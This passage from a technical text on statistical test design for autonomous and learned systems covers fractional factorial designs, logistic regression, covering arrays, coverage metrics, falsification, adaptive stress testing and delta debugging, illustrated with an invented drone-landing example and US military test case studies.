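$x_{\text{light}}$ therefore equals the product of the other four codes in every setting, so no analysis of these 16 settings can distinguish the effect of light from the four-way interaction of wind, surface, blur and angle. Statisticians call two such effects aliases. The interaction of any two factors is likewise an alias of the interaction of the other three, so the interaction of light and blur cannot be distinguished from that of wind, surface and angle. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing the fraction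 so that the aliases of the main effects are high-order interactions that nobody expects to matter.

Careless test plans create worse aliases by accident. In tests of a guided rocket, DOT&E found that all the low-altitude runs were at short range and all the high-altitude runs were at long range, so the analysts could not tell whether altitude or range caused the difference in performance between the two groups. Cutting the drone's design to eight settings would create a similar problem, because at least some factors would be aliased with the interaction of two others.

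The half fraction reduces the number of settings the team must test, but it needs just as many landings for the same power. With 160 landings, the team can make ten at each of 16 settings or five at each of 32. Both plans compare 80 landings with 80 for each factor, so they have the same power for each factor, but the full factorial has no aliases. The half fraction is worth using when each new setting takes time to set up, because someone has to wet the pad or refit the camera, or when the team can make only about 16 runs in total. In a simulator where changing settings takes no extra time, the full factorial is better.

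### Randomising, replicating and blocking

Conditions the team isn't studying also change during a test. Batteries age, the pad dries and the crew gets better. If the team flew all the sharp-camera landings first, it could mistake the effect of an ageing battery for an effect of blur. Randomising the order of the landings protects against such trends, including those the team has not thought of.

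Replication means making several landings at each setting to show how much the results vary when the factors stay the same. Details that are not factors, such as the timing of gusts and the position of shadows, should vary between landings. For learned components, training is another source of variation. The Department of Defense's manual warns that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models, so ten landings with one trained network are not enough to evaluate the method used to train it. To compare two training methods, the team would have to train several networks by each method and treat each network as one unit.

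Blocking deals with a known disturbance. If weather and crew differ between dates, the team can fly all 16 settings once on each of ten dates. A bad date then affects every setting equally, and the team can subtract that date's average in the analysis.

Light raises a difficulty, because the team cannot alternate between day and night from one landing to the next. On each date it has to fly the eight daytime settings in one session and the eight night settings in another. Statisticians call this a split-plot design: one factor changes only between sessions, and the others change within them. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation between sessions and $\sigma_e$ that between landings in the same session. With $W$ sessions at each level of light and $m$ landings per session, the variances of the estimated effects on a measurement such as miss distance are

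$$V_{\text{light}}=2\left(\frac{\sigma_s^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Wm}\right),\qquad V_{\text{other}}=\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{Wm}.$$

If $\sigma_s$ is 0.5 metres, $\sigma_e$ is 1 metre, $W$ is 10 and $m$ is 8, the standard error is 0.27 metres for light and 0.16 metres for each of the other factors. An analyst who ignored the sessions would report about 0.18 metres for light, which is a third too small. A team that made all its flights in one daytime session and one night session would have a standard error of 0.72 metres for light, and could not estimate it from the data.

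### Fitting a logistic regression

Suppose the team flies the half fraction in a simulator, where it can randomise everything, and gets the following invented results. Each cell gives the approach angle the design prescribes and the number of failures in ten landings.

| | Day, sharp | Day, blurred | Night, sharp | Night, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, dry | Steep: 1 | Shallow: 0 | Shallow: 1 | Steep: 4 |
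| Gusty, dry | Shallow: 1 | Steep: 2 | Steep: 0 | Shallow: 4 |
| Calm, wet | Shallow: 0 | Steep: 1 | Steep: 1 | Shallow: 4 |
| Gusty, wet | Steep: 2 | Shallow: 1 | Shallow: 1 | Steep: 5 |
| Failures in 40 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 17 |

The drone failed 8 of 80 landings by day (10 percent) and 20 of 80 at night (25 percent). Blur made a similar difference, with 7 failures without it and 21 with it. Wind (12 against 16), surface (13 against 15) and angle (12 against 16) made little difference. The bottom row shows an interaction that the separate averages for light and blur don't reveal, since almost all the extra failures came from night and blur together.

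A logistic regression expresses this as a model. It works with the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, because a straight-line model for $p$ itself could predict probabilities below zero or above one. With $N=1$ at night and 0 by day, and $B=1$ for a blurred camera and 0 for a sharp one,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1N+\beta_2B+\beta_3NB .$$

Because the model has four coefficients for four groups, we can calculate the estimates directly from the bottom row of the table. The odds are 4 to 36 by day with a sharp camera, so $\beta_0=\ln(4/36)=-2.20$. The other groups give $\beta_1=-0.32$, $\beta_2=0$ and $\beta_3=2.21$. The interaction coefficient, $\beta_3$, means that the odds at night with a blurred camera are about nine times ($e^{2.21}$) what the separate effects of night and blur would produce.

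The estimate is rough, with a standard error of 1.01 and a 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier of 1.3 to 66. The p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no interaction, is 0.03. That is reasonable evidence if the team suspected light and blur beforehand, but weak evidence if it searched all ten pairs and picked the most striking, because ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Because of the aliasing, wind, surface and angle acting together could also have produced the same pattern. Running the other 16 settings would settle both doubts.

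Whether two conditions interact can depend on the scale used to measure failure. Suppose a drone fails 10 percent of landings in easy conditions, 20 percent at night and 20 percent with blur. Adding the two increases predicts a 30 percent failure rate for night and blur together, while multiplying the baseline odds by both odds ratios predicts 36 percent. A measured rate of 36 percent would therefore count as an interaction on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale. Testers can avoid confusion by reporting the predicted failure rates along with the coefficients.

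The drone failed in 28 of 160 landings, or 17.5 percent, but this is not its failure rate in use, because the design put half of the landings at night and half with a blurred camera. Suppose a tenth of real landings are at night and a fifth are blurred, independently of the light. Then 72 percent are by day with a clear image, 18 percent by day with a blurred one, 8 percent at night with a clear image, and 2 percent at night with a blurred one. Weighted by these shares, the failure rate is 10.5 percent, provided that the other three factors matter as little as they seem to. DOT&E's memorandum calls averages across conditions usually meaningless, giving the example of a system that always works in one environment and never in another. That criticism applies to the raw average. The weighted average estimates the overall failure rate in real use, though the operator still can't use it to decide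 when to keep the drone on the ground.

Raw averages have misled testers by hiding differences in test conditions. A submarine's sonar did worse on average at detecting mines in the second of two tests because the second minefield contained a different mix of mines. When DOT&E's analysts compared the results for each type of mine, they found that the sonar's performance had barely changed.

Analysts can fit the same kind of model to data that did not come from a designed experiment, but they can conclude less from the results. DOT&E's slides analyse 392 firings of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from several phases of testing. The estimated success rate was 83 percent at ordinary temperatures and 64 percent in the cold. Nobody had randomly assigned temperatures to the firings, so the cold ones may also have differed in other ways.

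### Measuring distance instead of counting failures

Recording how far each landing is from the pad's centre gives more information than recording only whether it succeeded. If the limit is 4 metres, a landing 3.9 metres away and one 10 centimetres away both count as successes. Suppose the logarithm of the drone's miss distance follows a normal distribution with the same spread by day and at night. A change from 10 to 25 percent failures then corresponds to a shift of 0.61 standard deviations. Comparing the distances from 80 day landings and 80 night landings detects this shift with a power of 0.97, while comparing the numbers of failures has a power of 0.71. By measuring distances, the team could get the same power from about 70 landings in total as from the 160 it needs when it only counts failures.

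DOT&E's analysts found savings of a similar size when they replaced "detected or not" with the time until detection. They needed 166 runs with the pass-or-fail response and 98 with the time to find a factor that changes the probability of detection by 20 percentage points, with 80 percent power at a 10 percent significance level. The statistical model also used runs that ended without a detection. If an aircraft had not found its target after six hours, the analysts recorded the time as more than six hours.

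Fitting one model to all the settings also shortens the confidence intervals. In another of the office's examples, with 12 runs divided among four settings, the intervals were 25 to 50 percent shorter than when the analysts treated each setting separately. The single model let them estimate run-to-run variation from all 12 runs, whereas an estimate from only three runs is very poor.

Miss distance is a less reliable guide if a learned component's failures differ in kind from its usual errors. A drone that usually misses the pad by half a metre will land 30 metres away if its detector mistakes a painted roof there for the pad, and the trend in its usual misses would not predict that. The team should therefore keep counting failures as well, and check whether the large misses lie on the same curve as the small ones.

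### Designs chosen by computer

Sometimes no standard fractional design fits the experiment, perhaps because safety rules forbid steep approaches in gusts, one factor has six levels, or the budget allows exactly 23 landings. A computer can then search for the set of runs that gives the most precise estimates. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per run and one column per model term. In an ordinary linear regression, the variances of the estimated coefficients are proportional to the diagonal entries of $(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}$. The most common kind of optimal design, called D-optimal, maximizes the determinant of $X^{\mathsf T}X$, which shrinks the joint confidence region for all the coefficients.

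The computer's design is optimal only for the model the tester assumed. For example, a tester might use four runs to measure a straight-line effect of wind, coded from −1 to +1. Two runs at each end give a determinant of 16, while four evenly spaced runs give 8.9, so the computer will choose the ends. But runs only at the ends cannot show whether the drone does worst in moderate wind. For a logistic regression, the best design also depends on the unknown failure probabilities, which the tester has to guess in advance.

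DOT&E's case studies include a D-optimal test of a fighter radar against jamming. The test varied the jamming technique, which had six levels, and four other factors with two levels each. The design used 48 of the 96 possible combinations. Its power to detect a difference of two standard deviations was above 95 percent for the two-level factors but only 55 percent for the jamming techniques, because each technique appeared in about eight runs.

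### How the US military adopted designed experiments

In February 2009, technical leaders of the US military's operational test agencies met DOT&E staff and two specialists from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to agree on a common approach to design of experiments. The agreement that followed in May, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), endorsed the method for serious consideration in every test programme, but stated that it would not necessarily reduce the resources needed. In November, DOT&E's *T&E Initiatives* (2009) described screening out unimportant factors before the main operational test as essential.

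The endorsement became a condition of approval in October 2010. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010) required a test plan to state its goal, a quantitative response tied to the mission, the factors that affect that response, a method of varying those factors across developmental and operational tests, and the plan's statistical power and confidence. DOT&E's *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) reviewed two years of progress, and the accompanying case studies show what the method could achieve.

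One of them, an Air Force test of new software for the Maverick missile's seeker, resembles the drone's problem. The seeker finds a target in a television image by its contrast with the background. Pilots of A-10 attack aircraft carried the missile, without firing it, against stationary and moving targets at attack angles of 5, 15 and 25 degrees. The plan covered each of the 12 combinations of software, target and angle four times, and had 92 percent power to detect a difference of one standard deviation between the old and new software. The old software needed more attempts to lock on to stationary targets than to moving ones, while the new software handled both, so the size of the improvement depended on the target.

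Adoption was uneven. In the June 2013 memorandum about flawed designs, DOT&E's director told the Navy's test force that nearly all its plans used the wrong calculation of statistical power. They calculated the power to compare one overall average with one required value, which doesn't show whether the test can detect differences between conditions. He also rejected guidance in the force's manual that adding conditions can make a test grow exponentially, and gave the force 60 days to propose improvements.

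The policy on AI is broader and puts less weight on factorial designs. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual asks for tests based on current science, and its examples are combinatorial testing, differential testing (comparing several programs that do the same job), and fuzz testing (feeding a program random or malformed inputs).

### Experiments on learned components

Designed experiments remain uncommon in AI research, according to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025). The review describes one of the fullest examples, a 2021 study by Lian, Freeman, Hong and Deng of how classifiers perform when some classes are rare in the training data. It compared a neural network with XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, on two biological datasets with three classes each.

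The shares of the three classes in the training data must add up to one, so the experimenters could not vary them independently. They used a mixture design, which spreads its settings over a triangle whose corners are training sets with a single class. They also varied whether the test data had balanced classes, the same imbalance as the training data, or the reverse imbalance. They ran every combination three times, which produced 252 observations. The responses were the average of a standard accuracy score across the classes and the logarithm of the score's standard deviation across them.

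Balanced training data generally gave higher accuracy, and XGBoost did better than the neural network on both datasets. On one dataset, however, both algorithms did best with extra examples of the third class rather than an equal mixture. An experiment that varied one class's share with one algorithm would have missed much of this. The study tested classifiers on their own, so measuring how class balance affects a vehicle or a drone would need a separate experiment.

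Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, came closer to testing a physical system. Their team simulated a lens and camera in front of a learned object detector, then damaged pixels, dimmed the image, and doubled or halved the resolution. These changes to the simulated hardware affected the detector's performance even though its algorithm stayed the same. The team tested the four changes separately, so the results do not show whether dimming the image does more harm at low resolution. A factorial experiment, which would test dimming and resolution in combination, would be a simple extension.

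Factorial experiments can also be used to test language models. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) proposes factors for testing military systems in which a language model answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. The factors include the user's experience, the time available, whether a question contains a false assumption, and whether the documents contradict one another. Some of the proposed tests are blocked designs. For example, the tester asks each question with and without a typing error, so that differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. O'Brien also recommends including questions whose right answer is "no" or "I don't know", because training on human approval can make a model too ready to agree.

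This is a proposal, and O'Brien warns that even a short list of categories soon produces too many factors to test. The tables list eight factors for prompts and 18 for documents. With only two levels each, these 26 factors would have about 67 million combinations.

### Too many factors and sudden failures

Many researchers regard the size of the input space as the main obstacle to testing learned systems. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, judged it infeasible to cover such large spaces. For factorial experiments, the objection is that there are too many factors and that failures may begin abruptly at points the design does not include.

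An experiment can study many factors without testing every combination. Twenty factors with two levels each have over a million combinations, but a fraction with 32 settings can estimate the average effect of all twenty. With five landings at each setting, each level of every factor still gets 80 landings, so the power to detect a difference between 10 and 25 percent remains about 0.7. This kind of screening identifies the few factors worth studying in more detail. In DOT&E's case studies, the plan for a radar test with seven factors and 128 combinations began with 32 runs and added 20 more.

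The 32-setting design aliases each factor's effect with interactions between pairs of other factors, which means the results can't separate them. A second set of 32 runs that reverses every level separates the factors from the pairs, although the 190 possible pairs remain aliased with one another. Screening also depends on each important factor having some effect on average. The missile's range meets this condition, because long range was harmful at one airspeed and harmless at the other. But suppose a drone fails on wet pads by day, because of glare, and on dry pads at night, because the markings are hard to see. Light and surface would each show no average effect, and a screening test would discard both. Engineers who know about glare would keep both factors in the design, but with a learned component, one factor's effect may reverse with another in ways that no engineer expects.

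Abrupt boundaries are the more serious difficulty. If the team tests approach angles of 20 and 60 degrees, and the detector loses the pad between 35 and 40, the two-level design will never find the failure. If the team instead varied the angle at random over the whole range, about 20 of the 160 landings would fall in the bad band, and their failures would stand out. Random variation quickly becomes less effective when a failure depends on more factors. If the drone failed only when three factors were each in a bad eighth of their range, those conditions would make up 1/512 of the whole, and 160 random landings would have only a 27 percent chance of including at least one. Search methods, space-filling designs (which spread runs evenly through the range of conditions) and covering arrays (which include every combination of levels for any few factors) are better suited to finding such small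 failure regions.

Follow-up runs help when the first experiment has found a difference. After the half fraction, the drone team could fly at night with five levels of blur and 20 landings at each. If failures jumped from 2 in 20 to 14 in 20 between neighbouring levels, the team would know roughly how much blur made failures common and could add landings between those two levels. Freeman and Kerr recommend a systematic version of this approach for electronic-warfare systems that adapt through machine learning. Test facilities for these systems typically allow a few weeks and a couple of thousand runs. The tester starts with a sparse design and adds runs where the responses are most informative. Freeman and Kerr leave open whether those are the conditions with the largest errors or the most variable results, and when to stop adding runs. Because the extra runs cluster in particular conditions,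 the tester has to reweight the results before estimating a failure rate.

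## Choosing tests to find failures

A factorial experiment can measure the average effect of night or wind and still miss a failure that occurs only when several conditions coincide. To find such failures, testers can choose trials that systematically cover combinations of conditions, or use the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the drone team lists ten conditions with three levels each, such as day, dusk and night for lighting. These combine in $3^{10}=59{,}049$ ways, far too many to fly. Testers of ordinary software have long had the same problem, but research cited in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) found that most software faults depend on only two, three or four interacting settings. If a failure depends on only two conditions,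 the team needs to fly only enough combinations to include every pair of levels from different conditions.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so the trials must cover 405 combinations. Each trial sets all ten factors and therefore covers 45 combinations, so at least nine trials are needed. The actual minimum is higher because some combinations have to appear in more than one trial. The tables in Colbourn (2010) show that 14 trials are enough and 12 are too few.

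Such a plan is called a covering array. It has one row per trial and one column per factor, and for any $t$ factors, every combination of their levels appears in at least one row. The number $t$ is the array's strength.

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Trials in the smallest array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 13 or 14 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 39 to 45 |
| 4 | 17,010 | 117 to 159 |

Where the table gives a range, mathematicians have built an array of the larger size and proved that no array below the smaller size can work. Lanus and Freeman (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that, for a fixed strength and number of levels, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. A longer list of conditions therefore adds few trials. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008) publishes ready-made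 arrays, but some are substantially larger than the smallest known, according to Grömping in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*.

The half fraction that the drone team used to estimate effects is an orthogonal array, in which every combination of levels for two factors occurs equally often. That balance makes the averages comparable. A tutorial by NIST (2019) explains that a covering array needs each combination only once, so it exists for any list of factors and never has to be larger than an orthogonal array. For the drone's five two-level factors, the half fraction has 16 settings, but these six cover every pair:

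| Trial | Light | Wind | Surface | Camera | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Dry | Sharp | Shallow |
| 2 | Night | Calm | Dry | Blurred | Steep |
| 3 | Night | Gusty | Dry | Sharp | Steep |
| 4 | Night | Gusty | Wet | Sharp | Shallow |
| 5 | Day | Gusty | Wet | Blurred | Shallow |
| 6 | Day | Calm | Wet | Blurred | Steep |

Combinatorial coverage measures how complete a test set is. If $U^t$ is the set of all possible combinations of levels for $t$ factors, and $D^t$ is the set of those that appear in the test set $D$, then

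$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

The six trials contain all 40 pairs, so their two-way coverage is 100 percent. They contain 55 of the 80 possible triples, so their three-way coverage is 69 percent, and they could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

If only trial 2 fails, and failures are repeatable, the other five trials rule out every pair of conditions except the three that occur only in trial 2: night with calm air, night with a blurred camera, and a dry pad with a blurred camera. The team can test each of these pairs in a new landing. Larger designs called locating arrays make such follow-up trials unnecessary, but Lanus and Freeman knew of no case where anyone had used combinatorial methods to locate faults in AI systems.

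Failures of learned systems are often not repeatable, which weakens the method. In the drone team's factorial experiment, 17 of 40 landings at night with a blurred camera failed. Only trial 2 combines these two conditions, and at that rate a single landing would succeed 57 percent of the time. To have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure, the team would have to fly trial 2 six times. Since it does not know in advance which trial will reveal a failure, it would have to fly all six trials six times each, or 36 landings.

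### Comparing test data with training data

A learned component is likely to do worse on combinations missing from its training data. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the example of a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training photographs lacked huskies in snow. Both huskies and snow appeared in the data, so counting each separately would not have revealed the missing combination.

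Set-difference coverage finds such gaps. Let $S$ be the training data and $T$ the data from testing or use. The measure is the share of combinations in $T$ that are absent from $S$:

$$SDCC^t(T,S)=\frac{|T^t\setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}.$$

If photographs from the drone's first month of service contain 200 pairs of conditions, and 30 of these never occur in the training photographs, then the training set is missing 15 percent of the pairs. The list of the 30 missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, because it shows the developer which photographs to collect.

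In an earlier paper with the same title as the 2024 presentation, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and then tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by each of six angles. Four factors described each image: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, the amount of ink, and its place on a map of 25 regions. A second neural network had produced the map by compressing the images. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its factor values occurred among the upright digits.

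| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered | Images not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

The network did worse on the uncovered images at every angle, and at 90 degrees it did no better on them than guessing. Testers can therefore use missing combinations to build a difficult test set. Because the digit itself is one of the factors, they first need the right answer for each image. This version of the measure therefore could not be used to warn an operator about a new image in service.

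The percentage for a whole test set was a poor guide to accuracy. The share of test pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10 percent at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. The share of training pairs missing from the test set did track accuracy, rising from 4 to 28 percent as accuracy fell. Even that relationship disappeared in early experiments without the map, because rotating a digit hardly changes its ink or loops.

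In a second experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on digits at 15 degrees with one trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first network classified about 73 percent correctly and the second about 85 percent. They credit the second training set's better coverage. But that set covered only about 1,100 of the images that the first set did not, and the second network classified about 3,500 more images correctly. The second network was also trained on a third more images and on one of the test angles, which probably explains most of the gain.

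Cody and colleagues also say they have refuted a criticism by Li and colleagues, who had found that coverage of a neural network's internal units does not track its errors on natural images. But the measure Cody and colleagues use covers properties of the images, so their result does not answer Li's objection to internal coverage.

In a more realistic case, a model trained to recognise aircraft in aerial photographs of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy on the southern ones. According to Lanus and colleagues, the northern images contained 98 percent of the pairs of conditions in the southern images, and the southern images contained 88 percent of those in the northern images. The measure correctly predicted which model would lose accuracy, but with only two datasets it had an even chance of doing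 so by luck.

Coverage is informative only if the listed conditions affect the system. To find out which do, Lanus and colleagues trained aircraft detectors from scratch on satellite images, leaving out one combination of conditions each time. They then compared the results on test images with and without that combination. They checked whether five conditions affected precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of aircraft that the model finds).

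| Condition | p-value, precision | p-value, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Type of landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Camera angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The paper counts every p-value below 0.05 as an effect. With ten comparisons, a stricter limit of 0.005 would keep the risk of any false alarm near 5 percent, and only landscape and hour of day meet that limit. A tester who can run only a few tests should cover combinations of those two conditions first.

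Cody and Freeman looked for a more general link between coverage and errors in six public datasets, using three kinds of classifier. Accuracy ranged from 48 percent on a yeast dataset with ten classes to 93 percent on a dataset of car ratings. They split the examples into those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. The two shares differed in nearly every case, partly because the groups were different sizes. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the group of errors is one-ninth the size of the other and is bound to contain fewer combinations.

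They also tried transforming the features first, with algorithms that move examples of different classes further apart. This widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant change in five, and narrowed it in all three comparisons on the rice dataset. The count somewhat favors the transformations, because it uses the best of three algorithms for each comparison and the algorithms had access to the test labels.

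Set-difference coverage also treats a combination that appears once in the training data the same as one that appears a thousand times, although learning depends on frequency. Lanus and Freeman describe measures of frequency as preliminary. Covering a detector's inputs also does not establish that a drone using it is safe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that specialists at a seminar judged accuracy, input diversity and neural coverage to be limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

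### Using early results to choose later trials

A covering array fixes all its trials in advance and needs a few distinct levels for each condition. But many conditions vary continuously, such as the drone's approach angle, which could be anything from 20 to 60 degrees. A team that can fly only a few dozen landings can start with a coarse spread of trials, then concentrate the rest on conditions where the drone seems close to failing.

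The starting trials should cover the space of test conditions evenly. A Latin hypercube does this by dividing the range of every condition into as many equal slices as there are trials and using each slice once. With ten trials, each slice of the approach angle is 4 degrees wide. If the detector loses the pad between 35 and 40 degrees, at least one trial is certain to fall in that band, because the band contains the whole slice from 36 to 40 degrees. Ten angles chosen at random would all miss the band 26 percent of the time. The guarantee applies to one condition at a time, so the trials can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are each in a narrow range.

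The team then fits a statistical model to the results. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any untested setting $x$ it gives a predicted miss distance $\mu(x)$ and a standard error $\sigma(x)$, which is small near past trials and grows away from them. The drone fails if it misses by more than 4 metres, so the model is most likely to be wrong about pass or fail where

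$$u(x)=\frac{|\mu(x)-4|}{\sigma(x)}$$

is smallest. The team flies the next landing there, refits the model and repeats.

Suppose the model predicts a miss of 3.5 metres at one setting, with a standard error of 0.5, and 3.0 metres at another, with a standard error of 2. The values of $u$ are 1 and 0.5, and the chances that the prediction is on the wrong side of the limit are 16 and 31 percent. The second setting is the better one to test, although its predicted miss is further from the limit. A common rule is to stop testing when $u$ exceeds 2 at every setting, which means each prediction has less than a 2.3 percent chance, under the model, of being on the wrong side.

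That figure assumes that performance changes smoothly between tested settings. Performance may not change smoothly when the system has a learned component, so it is sensible to reserve some trials for settings that the model predicts are safe.

### Falsification

Falsification searches for a single input that makes a system break a stated requirement. It needs a number for how close each run came to breaking it. Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, which also defines this safety margin. Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control must keep a safe distance from the car in front throughout a 50-second drive. The margin is the smallest excess over the safe distance at any moment:

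$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 50}\left[d(t)-d_{\text{safe}}(t)\right].$$

A negative margin means that the car broke the requirement. If the car only has to reach some state eventually, the formula uses the largest value over time instead of the smallest. If it has to meet several requirements, the overall margin is the smallest of the separate ones. Taking the smallest can misdirect the search when the margins have different units. For example, a landing that is 2 metres inside its position limit and 0.1 metres per second inside its speed limit has an overall margin of 0.1, even if the position is the greater danger. Testers therefore usually rescale the margins first.

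The search starts with a few random inputs, which in this example are different ways for the car in front to accelerate and brake. A simulator runs each one and computes its margin. If gentle braking leaves 12 metres and hard braking leaves 5, an optimisation algorithm tries harder or later braking. The search continues until the margin is negative or the budget runs out. Testers don't need to know how the controller works to use this method.

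Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, built the first public benchmark for trying this on learned controllers. They used reinforcement learning to train replacements for the conventional controllers in nine simulated systems, including a lane-keeping car, a rocket, a wind turbine and a chemical reactor. They then ran four search algorithms 30 times on each version, with up to 300 simulations per run. The table gives the number of runs that found a violation for some of the versions.

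| System and controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, learned (DDPG) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every algorithm missed, in all of its runs, at least one violation that another algorithm found. On the learned fuel controller, one algorithm found a violation in all 30 runs, after about seven simulations on average, while two others failed in all 30. A tester who had only one of those two would have had no reason to suspect the controller. Running several different algorithms reduces this risk for little extra effort.

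Song and colleagues concluded that falsification works poorly on several learned controllers. The fuel controller results support this, but the last row does not. When no algorithm finds a violation, the controller may be safe or the searches may be too weak, and the results don't show which.

The benchmark dates from 2021, and its controllers took measured quantities such as speed and distance as inputs. Experiments from 2026 use a simulated rover that steers by camera and simulated cars that drive between obstacles. They focus on the work that remains after a search has found failures.

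### Searching for the most likely failure

A falsification algorithm may return a failure that would never happen, such as a drone that crashes in a gust stronger than any on record. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software. It treats the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts and sensor errors, as moves in a game, and a search algorithm chooses one move at each time step. If $p(x_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$, the algorithm looks for the sequence that ends in a failure and has the largest value of

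$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t).$$

Reinforcement learning can search for failures. The algorithm receives $\ln p(x_t)$ as a reward at each step, so less likely disturbances give a lower reward, and it receives a penalty at the end if the drone lands safely. The penalty is smaller for a near miss, which steers the search towards failures.

Suppose that gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and that two sequences of four gusts make the drone miss the pad. One has a single gust of 8 metres per second and three moments of calm, and the other has four gusts of 3 metres per second. Their scores, without a constant that both share, are $-8^2/8=-8$ and $-4\times3^2/8=-4.5$. The second sequence is $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, times as likely, so the algorithm would report that one, and the engineers would probably learn more from it.

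The answer depends on the model of the disturbances. If real gusts come in clusters but the model treats them as independent, the model will underestimate the probability of the run of four gusts. The most likely failure is also only one of many, so its probability is not the failure rate.

### Simulators that give varying results

A search compares margins, so it becomes unreliable if the same test gives a different margin each time. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list the causes: rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which a computer runs parallel tasks, delays in image processing and in messages between programs, and randomness in the controller. They cite experiments on simulated driving in which Amini and colleagues distinguish a soft and a hard form of this flakiness. Depending on the set-up, the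 soft form affected 4 to 68 percent of tests and the hard form up to 74 percent.

When results vary between repeats, a search for the lowest margin tends to select situations whose results were low by chance. Suppose that 100 landing situations are equally safe, each with an average margin of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres between repeats. If the team simulates each situation once, the lowest of the 100 margins will be about $1-2.5\times0.5=-0.25$ metres. The search will report that situation as a failure and look for worse ones nearby, although it is no more dangerous than the other 99.

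The remedy is to rerun the worst situations and judge them by the new runs alone. In this example, each rerun would have only a 2.3 percent chance of failing. In a situation that really does fail one time in five, ten reruns would show at least one failure 89 percent of the time. If every test were repeated ten times, the same number of runs would cover only a tenth as many situations, so it is better to run most situations once and repeat only those that look worst.

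### Finding what caused a failure

A failing simulation can last for hours and contain thousands of events, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging, a method developed for ordinary software, removes parts of a test as long as the test still fails. Suppose a drone flight has eight events and fails only if events 3 and 6 both occur. The algorithm first runs each half alone, and neither fails. It then removes a quarter at a time. The flight still fails after events 1 and 2 are removed, and again after 7 and 8 are removed, which leaves events 3 to 6. The algorithm then removes single events until only 3 and 6 remain. It stops there because the flight passes if either one is removed.

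When a simulator's results vary between runs, a shortened test may pass by chance, and the algorithm will wrongly restore the part it had just removed. Valle and colleagues therefore run the original test many times, sort its failures into types, and accept a shortened test only if its failures statistically match one type. Running every shortened test many times takes too long, so a faster variant of their method makes provisional decisions and repeats runs only where necessary.

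Valle and colleagues tried these methods on software from the lift company Orona that assigns lifts to passengers, and on a small simulated rover steered by a neural network. The faster version had a lower median running time in all nine scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the original tests. Their median reproduction rate was 100 percent on two of the three rover circuits and above 80 percent on the third. Valle and colleagues explain that shortening removes events that add irrelevant randomness. The selection probably contributes too, because a candidate that fails reliably is more likely to be kept in each round.

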